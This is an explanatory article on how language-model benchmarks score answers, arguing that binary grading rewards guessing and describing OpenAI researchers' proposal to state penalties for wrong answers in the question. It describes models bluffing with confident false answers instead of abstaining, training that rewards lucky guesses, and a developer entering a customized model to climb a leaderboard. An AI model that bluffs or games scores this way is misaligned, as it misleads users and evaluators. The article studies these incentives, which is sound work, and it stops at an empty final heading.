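# Penalizing wrong answers in AI benchmarks: the proposals, who adopted them, and whether models changed

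## How benchmarks score language models and why guessing pays

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a grading method, that researchers use to compare models. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable model that admits its uncertainty. Since 2025, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have argued that this scoring is part of why models still make things up, and that benchmarks should instead deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

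The public sees benchmark scores mainly in leaderboards and system cards. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's report on its tests of a model at release.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader rates the model's replies and the training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

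OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Models that lack a fact often hallucinate when abstaining would be better. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. None abstained, and all three were wrong: ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

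Some false answers originate in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but no pattern in the text reveals a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), proved for a simplified setting that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Post-training could in principle correct this by teaching the model to abstain, but it has done so only in part, and benchmark scoring is a proposed reason.

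### Binary grading

Binary grading gives a correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention 0. Accuracy, usually the main figure reported, is the share of all questions answered correctly, so abstentions count the same as wrong answers.

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or blank one, a model can't lower its score by guessing rather than leaving a blank. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. If the model can rule out two of the options, a guess earns 0.5 on average.

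Kalai and colleagues put the general case as their Observation 1. Suppose the test-taker has some beliefs, however vague, about which answer the grader will accept. The expected score of any answer is then just the probability that it is right. For the best available answer, r*:

E[score of r*] = Pr(r* is right) > 0 = score of "I don't know"

The proof, which the preprint calls trivial, takes one step. There are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right, so their chances of being right add up to at least 1 and cannot all be zero. At least one answer therefore has a positive expected score, which is higher than the expected score for abstaining. The result is useful because it assumes so little. It holds whatever the model believes, so a model with a 1% chance of being right should still answer. It also holds for models that can search the web, whenever the search fails to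 settle the question.

One small exception is that a guess and an abstention both score zero if the grader would accept no answer at all. More importantly, Observation 1 describes the best policy for maximizing the score, but whether real models follow that policy depends on how developers trained them.

Accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as a blank, so it hides the errors that guessing adds. Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions, and each can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at random on the other 40. If the first model leaves those 40 blank, it scores 60% with no wrong answers. If the second guesses on all of them, it gets about 10 more right by chance and scores about 70%, but it also gives about 30 wrong answers. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank the second model higher.

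On questions without listed options luck is worth much less (a random birthday is right one time in 365), but it can still decide a ranking. OpenAI gives a real case from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy might mean that it knew slightly more, so Kalai and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison with GPT-5-mini. Without an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini again trailed, with 16.0% accuracy to o4-mini's 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's advantage had come from its greater tendency to guess.

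Automatic grading can give bluffing a further advantage over abstaining. Many benchmarks use a second language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference, and these models sometimes mark a long wrong answer as right, an error that doesn't benefit abstentions.

### Ten influential benchmarks

Observation 1 would matter little if binary grading were rare, so Kalai and colleagues checked how each benchmark on four well-known leaderboards treats "I don't know".

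Two of the leaderboards combine existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, had five when the team consulted it in June 2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for openly available models, had six. Three appear on both, so the two leaderboards cover eight different benchmarks. The other two leaderboards cover one benchmark each, which brings the total to ten. SWE-bench tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

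| Benchmark | Leaderboard | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | HELM, Open LLM | Right option | None |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | HELM, Open LLM | Right option | None |
| IFEval (following instructions) | HELM, Open LLM | Text that meets each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | HELM | Match with reference answer | None |
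| WildBench (real users' requests) | HELM | Rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |
| BBH (23 hard tasks) | Open LLM | Right option or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 (competition problems) | Open LLM | Match with reference answer | None |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | Open LLM | Right option | None |
| SWE-bench (software problems from GitHub) | Its own | Code that passes the tests | None |
| HLE | Its own | Right option or match with reference | None |

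Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. That count slightly overstates the problem, because abstaining would not be equally useful on all nine. On GPQA or HLE, a model may well lack a fact, and "I don't know" would be an honest reply. IFEval's tasks include writing a summary of more than 300 words with no commas, for which it is hard to see what a useful abstention would be.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is the exception. It contains 1,024 requests from real conversations with chatbots, and a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, rates each reply with the help of a checklist. A rating of 3 or 4 means that the reply is poor and does not help the user in any meaningful way. A rating of 5 or 6 means that it is fair but has problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations.

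"I don't know" does not help the user solve anything, so it would plausibly be rated 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 given to a reply that is partly made up. The published score subtracts 5 from each rating and doubles the result, so a 3 or 4 becomes −4 or −2, while a 5 or 6 becomes 0 or +2. Abstaining would therefore lose points even though a partly made-up reply would not. The rubric also lists "missing key information" beside hallucinations as a fault of replies rated 5 or 6, so a model that leaves out a doubtful detail may score no better than one that invents it. This is an inference from the rubric's wording. Kalai and colleagues say only that an abstention "may" score lower, and they did not test this by giving the judge abstentions.

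Some tests do reward admitting ignorance, even within HELM. Its separate safety leaderboard includes BBQ, a test of social bias in which the correct answer to many questions is that one cannot tell. HLE reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and in 2025 most models did very badly on HLE, with errors above 70%. But a model can be well calibrated without declining to answer when it is unsure. If it answered every question wrongly and attached 0% confidence to each answer, its calibration error would be zero.

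The sample is small and now dated, and the researchers picked it by prominence, not at random. Hugging Face stopped updating the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025, and HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and HLE under "Legacy Evaluations".

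The practice of counting only successes has continued since these tests, although Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a measure of non-hallucination 5% of the weight in its main index. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), still described standard benchmarks as typically measuring accuracy on one attempt or on several. The several-attempt measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k tries succeeds, so it rewards guessing even more than single-attempt accuracy does.

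### From a score to a model

A benchmark score changes a model only if someone acts on it. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers can act on a score by choosing among versions of a model, advertising the result, or building a similar grader into training.

During development, teams constantly try out different data, model designs and training methods, and keep what scores well. Kalai and colleagues show how selecting by accuracy could affect such a choice. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. For GPT-5, this check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. The other three models lost between 3 and 13 points of accuracy. A team that selects by accuracy would therefore reject the check. The experiment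 shows the incentive but does not document any company making that choice. Kalai and colleagues do say generally that developers effectively optimize scores throughout development, and their statement carries some weight because most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

Developers' use of benchmark scores in advertising is better documented publicly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that this revised version of SWE-bench "became a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise gave results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE. OpenAI has since dropped SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, meaning that benchmark material had leaked into training data. The replacement it recommended at the time, SWE-Bench Pro, is also scored by pass rate.

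Companies sometimes build a special version of a model to improve its rank on a prominent leaderboard. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a statement about Meta's Llama 4 from LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between pairs of replies. It said the version Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and LMArena changed its policies as a result. Because LMArena uses votes rather than binary grading, this episode is not direct evidence about guessing.

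Training rewards would encourage guessing most directly. If the grader in reinforcement learning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, Observation 1 applies with "reward" in place of "score", and each lucky guess makes the model a little more likely to guess again, even if no one looks at a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues say little about how far developers train this way, beyond the broad claim that language models are "optimized to be good test-takers".

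The case for changing how benchmarks are scored depends on at least one of these routes being strong, and it matters which one. If developers select and advertise models by accuracy, penalizing wrong answers on the main leaderboards would make cautious models more valuable to them. If the pressure comes mostly from private training rewards, models would keep guessing even after leaderboards adopted a penalty, until developers changed the rewards too. If all three routes are weak, a penalty would reorder the rankings without changing how models behave.

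## How a penalty for wrong answers works

The usual proposal keeps 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. It gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so on average answering is worth

p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering pays only if this expression is positive, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

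p > L/(1 + L) = t

This t is the confidence threshold. When L = 0, t is zero and grading is binary, so any guess scores better on average than a blank. The table gives the thresholds for the most common penalties, with the average score from answering for a model that guesses blindly among four options and for one that is 80% sure.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Blind guess (p = 0.25) | Fairly sure (p = 0.8) |
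|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.5 | −1 |

(The September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. This is a misprint, since the preprint's own formula, L = t/(1 − t), gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

L is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels, so at L = 9 a model needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. No single value of L suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out, for example, that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator.

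A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then earns p points on average, so the model should again answer only if p > t. The two schemes always rank models identically, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns a right answer into 1, an abstention into 0 and a wrong answer into −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their experiments because it is easier to explain: if abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

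### Two models and a blank sheet

Suppose models A and B take a test of 100 questions. A answers nearly all of them, while B leaves 40 blank. The third column shows a model that always abstains.

| | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | 37 | 10 | 0 |
| Blank | 6 | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy (L = 0) | 57 | 50 | 0 |
| Net score (L = 1) | 20 | 40 | 0 |
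| Score at L = 3 | −54 | 20 | 0 |
| Score at L = 9 | −276 | −40 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 20% | 0% |

A has higher accuracy, but B has a higher net score. A gave 34 more answers than B and got 7 more right and 27 more wrong, so about 21% of its extra answers were right. B leads once the threshold exceeds about 21%, which corresponds to a penalty of only about a quarter of a point per wrong answer.

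At L = 9, both models score lower than the one that never answers. A model's total is positive only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds t. That share is 61% for A (57 of 94), which is above a threshold of 0.5 but below 0.75, and 83% for B (50 of 60), which is above 0.75 but below 0.9. Many of B's answers could still have had a more than 90% chance of being right. B would have scored above zero if it had given only those, but it would have needed to be given the penalty in advance and be able to identify those answers.

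The size of the negative scores means little. In the reward version at t = 0.9, the same three models score 62.4, 86 and 90 out of 100. A's −276 looks much worse than its 62.4, but both describe the same performance.

The hallucination rate in the last row is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, as Artificial Analysis defines it for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. For A that is 37 out of 43, and for B it is 10 out of 50. The rate is useful for showing how often a model makes something up when it fails to give the right answer. But it would be easy to game if it were the only measure used to rank models, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect 0%. The rate can also be high for a very good model. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no blanks has a hallucination rate of 100%, yet it would beat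 A, B and the silent model at every penalty in the table.

On the SimpleQA figures that OpenAI published, o4-mini's net score is −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is −4, so even the more cautious model would have scored slightly higher by answering no questions. Among the four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested, Grok 4 had higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.5 (49% to 37%) but a lower net score (2 to 7). A team selecting by net score would have kept the answer-twice consistency check from the previous section, which lowered accuracy but raised the net scores of all four models, including GPT-5's from 5 to 28.

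### Earlier uses of the idea

The threshold rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) showed that a system that sorts inputs into classes should decline to classify an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a fixed threshold. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs.

Chow's proof assumes that the system has the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper, showed that the rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors. Language models often make such errors by overestimating how likely they are to be right. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time when its estimate is 90%. If it follows the rule at L = 9, it will answer those questions and lose an average of 3 points on each.

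Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades, a practice called negative marking. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the American AMC mathematics contests among the tests that have deducted points for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. The SAT, the American college admission test, also used to penalize wrong answers.

These penalties are mostly far smaller than the ones in the table above because they are meant to offset the gain from blind guessing. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on questions with five options. That puts the threshold at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which is exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. With k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option still gains by guessing. NEET's penalty is slightly smaller than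 that. It gives 4 marks for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one on four-option questions, so a blind guess still gains a quarter of a mark on average. A model benchmark with L = 1 or more is much stricter, because the test-taker has to withhold some answers that are better than chance to get the best score.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the penalty when it redesigned the test in 2016. It presented the change as a simplification that would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. This is a reasonable aim for an admission test because nobody acts on a student's wrong answer, whereas a chatbot's user may well act on a wrong answer from the chatbot.

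Negative marking is also known to treat cautious people worse than bold ones who know just as much. A student who can rule out one of the five options on an SAT question gains about 0.06 points on average by guessing, but some students will still leave it blank. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, a 2018 study of university exams, compared negative marking with a format in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. Students left fewer blanks when they crossed out options. In one exam, this format significantly narrowed the gap between men and women in how many blanks they left, though average grades did not rise. The evidence on gender is mixed. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, from 2013, found no significant difference between men and women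 on its negatively marked tests.

A model's penalized score depends on both its knowledge and its willingness to answer. Too much caution lowers the score, just as bluffing does. At L = 1, a model that leaves a blank where it had an 80% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. A low net score could therefore come from ignorance, overconfidence or too much caution, and readers need separate counts of right, wrong and blank responses to tell which.

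Several benchmarks for language models gave abstentions some value before OpenAI's 2025 proposal. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published in 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. A blank earned full credit on those questions and nothing on the others, so a model had a reason to leave a blank only if the question was more likely to be unanswerable than the model's best answer was to be right. If the passage seemed to contain the answer but the model couldn't find it, the model should still guess.

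Meta's CRAG benchmark, from 2024, tests systems that look up information before answering. A perfect answer earns 1 point, an acceptable one with minor flaws earns 0.5, a missing one earns 0, and an incorrect one loses 1 point. Apart from the half marks, this is the net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Its threshold is 0.5, meaning that answering raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

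The OpenAI researchers who published SimpleQA in 2024, Wei and colleagues, suggested two ways to take errors into account. One was an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of its attempted questions that it gets right. With c right answers and a attempts on N questions, this works out as

F = 2c/(N + a)

An extra guess adds p to c on average and 1 to a, so it raises F whenever p > F/2. The threshold therefore depends on how good the model is. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure, and the threshold never exceeds 50%, even for a nearly perfect model. The F-score puts B ahead of A in the example above, by 62.5% to 58.8%, but it discourages only the least confident guesses. The other suggestion was to choose a fixed penalty for wrong answers and report the average score, which is the rule derived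 at the start of this section.

So the formula was available on a well-known benchmark from a leading developer a year before OpenAI's proposal, but it did not become the standard way to report the result. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the headline number for SimpleQA "despite its authors' intentions".

### Why not just measure calibration?

Calibration error, which HLE already reports, is an alternative to penalties. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 40 of them right, its calibration error on that group is zero.

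Kalai and colleagues give two counterexamples to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. The first is the model from the previous section that is always wrong, with 0% confidence, and is therefore perfectly calibrated. The second answers every question correctly with 0% confidence, so it never hallucinates but has a calibration error of 100%.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, has an advantage over calibration error because it also depends on how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of (c − y)², so lower is better. Model A could state 61% confidence in each of its 94 answers and have almost no calibration error, even though those numbers would not help a user tell the good answers from the bad ones. Its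 Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0 for a model that states 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones. The Brier score also rewards honesty, because a model minimizes its expected score by stating p, the true probability that its answer is right.

But the Brier score fails on the same two counterexamples. The model that is always wrong with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0, and the model that is always right with 0% confidence gets the worst possible score, 1. Like calibration error, the Brier score measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it doesn't reward a model for giving more correct answers.

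There is a neat connection between the Brier score and penalties. Take the version of the scoring rule that pays t for abstaining, and imagine a benchmark that uses every threshold from 0 to 1 equally often. A model with stated confidence c answers when t is below c, earning y each time, and abstains when t is above c, earning t. Its average score on the question is

cy + (1 − c²)/2 = ½[1 + y − (c − y)²]

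Averaged over all questions, this equals (1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2. Scoring across a full range of penalties therefore measures both knowledge and honest confidence. Both strange models above would score 0.5, the same as a model that always abstains. That seems right, because a model with no confidence in anything would never answer and so would be useless to its user.

In practice a benchmark will use one penalty or a few, which loses information about how confident the model is. At L = 1, an answer that the model is 51% sure of looks the same as one that it is 99% sure of. But a penalty applies to the response that the user would see, and the model doesn't have to state a percentage. Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it with a low confidence percentage, particularly for users who ignore such warnings.

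### When the answer key is wrong

Penalties make mistakes in the benchmark more expensive. Suppose a share q of the answer keys is wrong, and a flawless model gives the true answer to every question. It earns 1 point on the good keys and loses L on the bad ones, so its average score is

(1 − q) − qL = 1 − q(1 + L)

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the flawless model scores 95% at L = 0, 90% at L = 1, 80% at L = 3 and 50% at L = 9. Its score falls to zero when the share of wrong keys, q, reaches 1/(1 + L), which equals 1 − t. At L = 9, a flawless model therefore scores zero on a benchmark with 10% wrong keys, the same as a model that never answers.

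When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that knows the correct answer and gives it scores −L, while a model that doesn't know and abstains scores 0. A model that memorized the wrong key from leaked benchmark material scores 1.

A preprint released on December 1, 2026 found errors in the answer key for MMLU, an older and widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answers of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer against the key on 69 questions. The researchers could determine the correct answer to 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models' shared answer was right on 61. One question asked how importing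 a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key was that both fall. The models all correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP doesn't change because the purchase adds to consumption what it subtracts from net exports.

An earlier expert review of MMLU had already found 34 of the 63, so 29 were new. That review had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison. Adding the 29 new ones brings the number of keys known to be wrong to at least 114, or 2.1%. Because of these wrong keys, a flawless model would score 97.9% on accuracy, 95.8% at L = 1 and 78.9% at L = 9.

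The true share is probably higher, since checking for unanimous disagreement misses many wrong keys. EconoTimes reports that only 34 of the 85 keys corrected by the earlier review differed from the answers of all 12 models. Bad questions are also concentrated in some subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind that review, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analyzed. Some errors were simple, such as a key that listed C when the source gave the answer as B.

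Models share misconceptions, so their agreement on an answer doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, and someone still has to check each disputed question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a test of questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their errors were unrelated.

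Faulty questions and answer keys look like a bigger problem on harder benchmarks, where models also have the most reason to abstain. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of HLE's 2,500 questions without changes, revised another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the faults were in the wording of the question rather than the key. Eight leading models gained 7–10 points of accuracy on average with the new version. If that gain came entirely from good answers that the old version had marked wrong, the same faults would have lowered the models' scores by 14–20 points at L = 1 and 70–100 points at L = 9. Measuring calibration error instead would not avoid the problem, because a wrong key makes a rightly confident model look overconfident.

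Faulty answer keys sometimes hurt all models about equally and leave the ranking intact. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys, and a second reviewer was instructed to defend the published key. Of the 107 questions that all twelve models in the study had missed, 65 had a faulty or disputable key. Removing every flagged question raised each model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order only by separating two models that had been tied. Stanford AI Lab found a larger effect on the ranking in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Up to 5% of the questions had flaws, and correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place. Both studies ranked models by accuracy. Under a penalty for wrong answers, the ranking would probably be less stable, because models that abstain more would be penalized on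 fewer of the questions with faulty keys.

A grader can make mistakes even when the answer key is perfect. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors on physics benchmarks by whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault, and counts only the model's errors as real. A penalty applies whichever was at fault, so a benchmark that adopts L = 9 needs keys and graders that are together wrong on far fewer than one question in ten.

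## OpenAI's proposal to state the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, in the benchmarks that developers already care about. Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers have mostly kept the penalty in the scoring formula, which isn't shown to the model. For example, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted models to skip the SimpleQA questions they were not confident about, but the questions include neither that instruction nor a confidence threshold.

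Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang worked on the paper at OpenAI, and their coauthor, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. Nature received their article on July 1, 2025, and published it on April 22, 2026. The preprint, released in September 2025, made a theoretical case for "explicit confidence targets", and Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The Nature article introduced the term "open rubric" and added experiments on six models.

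### The argument

The pretraining half of the paper explains where false answers first come from. Kalai and colleagues consider a classifier that must separate valid statements from errors, given an even mix of the two. Any language model can serve as this classifier if a statement is labeled valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. The classifier does well on spelling but badly on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For those facts, the bound is the one given earlier, the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus three corrections. With a hundred million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, two of the corrections total about two percentage points. The third measures how badly calibrated the model is,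 and pretraining pushes it toward zero. A pretrained model will therefore make such errors even if its training text contains no falsehoods.

The other half explains why post-training leaves many of these errors in place, although researchers know many techniques that reduce hallucination. As the first section described, developers judge these techniques mainly by accuracy, so a technique that makes a model abstain more often makes it look worse on almost any test.

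Researchers have written several hallucination benchmarks, but Kalai and colleagues argue that better ones are not enough. They compare hallucination with a milder fault, opening too many replies with "Certainly". A single test can deal with that habit because dropping the word barely affects a model's other scores, but a model that stops guessing loses points on every accuracy benchmark. In OpenAI's announcement, they wrote that a good hallucination test has little effect against "hundreds of traditional accuracy-based evals".

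The proposal depends on this step, which in turn depends on how developers weigh one score against another. OpenAI's own record is evidence against the strongest version of this step. The company released gpt-5-thinking-mini, a more cautious model than the older o4-mini, even though it scored two points lower on SimpleQA accuracy. A small loss on one accuracy benchmark did not prevent that release, but a loss on every benchmark at once might matter more.

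Kalai and colleagues don't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Some questions, such as those about an unlisted birthday, have no answer a model could find, and scoring by accuracy will keep rewarding guesses on them. A model also doesn't need to be large to abstain well. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be.

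### What the question would say

The preprint proposes adding an instruction to each benchmark question. Its sample begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring rule, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The benchmark's designers would set t to a value such as 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. For net score, the Nature article suggests the wording "incorrect answers receive −1 (hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct)".

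An open rubric doesn't have to include a penalty. At t = 0, the text says that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess if unsure. *SimpleQA Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a working example. Epoch AI runs models on Google's revised version of SimpleQA and follows each question with a short prompt that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and says there is no penalty for being wrong.

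Earlier hallucination researchers mostly did not tell models about the penalty for wrong answers. The preprint names one notable exception, Wu and colleagues (2025), who used "risk-informing" prompts.

Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty in the question partly because developers would struggle to agree on a hidden one. The ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't specify the size of the gaps, so any penalty above zero fits. If a benchmark applied a hidden penalty of 3, a developer that had tuned its model for a penalty of 1 could reasonably complain, as students would if they learned after an exam that they had lost marks for mistakes. Stating the penalty makes the grading fair even when the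 number is somewhat arbitrary or random.

Stating the penalty also changes what a high score means. The model scores well by following an instruction to be right as often as possible and to abstain when its chance of being right is below the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model can score well because its usual level of caution happens to suit the grader's formula.

Kalai and colleagues want these instructions in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, so that sensible abstention no longer puts a model at a disadvantage on the tests that developers advertise. They have not tried this, as all their experiments use SimpleQA. Its grader already separates wrong answers from unattempted ones, and its short factual questions make "I don't know" a natural reply. The designers of a benchmark that asks for a software patch would first have to decide what counts as abstaining.

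### Why one model can be best at every penalty

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. On 40 of them it has a 95% chance of being right, on 30 a 60% chance, and on the other 30 a 20% chance. The table shows its expected results under three fixed policies.

| Questions the model answers | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 38 | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
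| The 70 with at least a 60% chance | 56 | 14 | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| The 40 with a 95% chance | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

If the questions don't state the penalty, the model has to use the same policy at every penalty, and every policy does badly at some penalty. When the questions state it, the model can answer everything at L = 0, skip the 20% questions at L = 1, and answer only the 95% questions at L = 3 and L = 9. It then scores 62, 42, 32 and 20, the best result in each column, even though its chance of answering each question correctly hasn't changed.

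This removes the conflict between accuracy and caution within one model, but the ranking of two models with different knowledge can still depend on the penalty. For example, suppose a specialist is certain of 50 answers and has no idea about the other 50, while a generalist has a 90% chance of being right on each of the 100. The generalist leads 90 to about 50 at L = 0, while the specialist leads 50 to 0 at L = 9. The preprint claims only that a single model "may be best" across all thresholds.

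### Behavioral calibration

Kalai and colleagues call the ideal response to a stated threshold behavioral calibration. The model answers when its chance of being right is above t and abstains when it is below. (The preprint's definition has the model abstain when this probability is "greater" than the target, which is a slip. The sample instruction has it the right way round.)

The preprint suggests auditing this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. An auditor would ask a model the same questions at several values of t and count the right, wrong and blank responses each time. The model should leave more blanks as t rises, and at each threshold the share of non-blank answers that are right should be above t.

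A model that was far too cautious could pass both of those checks, so the auditor should also look at the extra answers the model gives when the threshold falls. In the example above, lowering t from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 30 answers, of which 18 (60%) are right. That accuracy is between the two thresholds, as it should be. If 28 of the 30 (93%) had been right, the model would have been withholding answers at 0.9 that it should have given.

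An audit like this avoids a problem with measuring confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to text. There may be a huge number of ways to word a correct answer, so any one wording can have a low probability even when the model is very likely to be right.

The earlier comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini allows a partial audit of this kind. The two models swap places in accuracy when the prompt tells both to guess. The figures are percentages of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

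| | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer about 62 more questions in every 100 and get about 6 more right. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so leaving those questions blank was better on average at any threshold above 9%. But only 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave without the instruction were right, so it still answered too readily for a threshold of 50%.

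### The four-model case study

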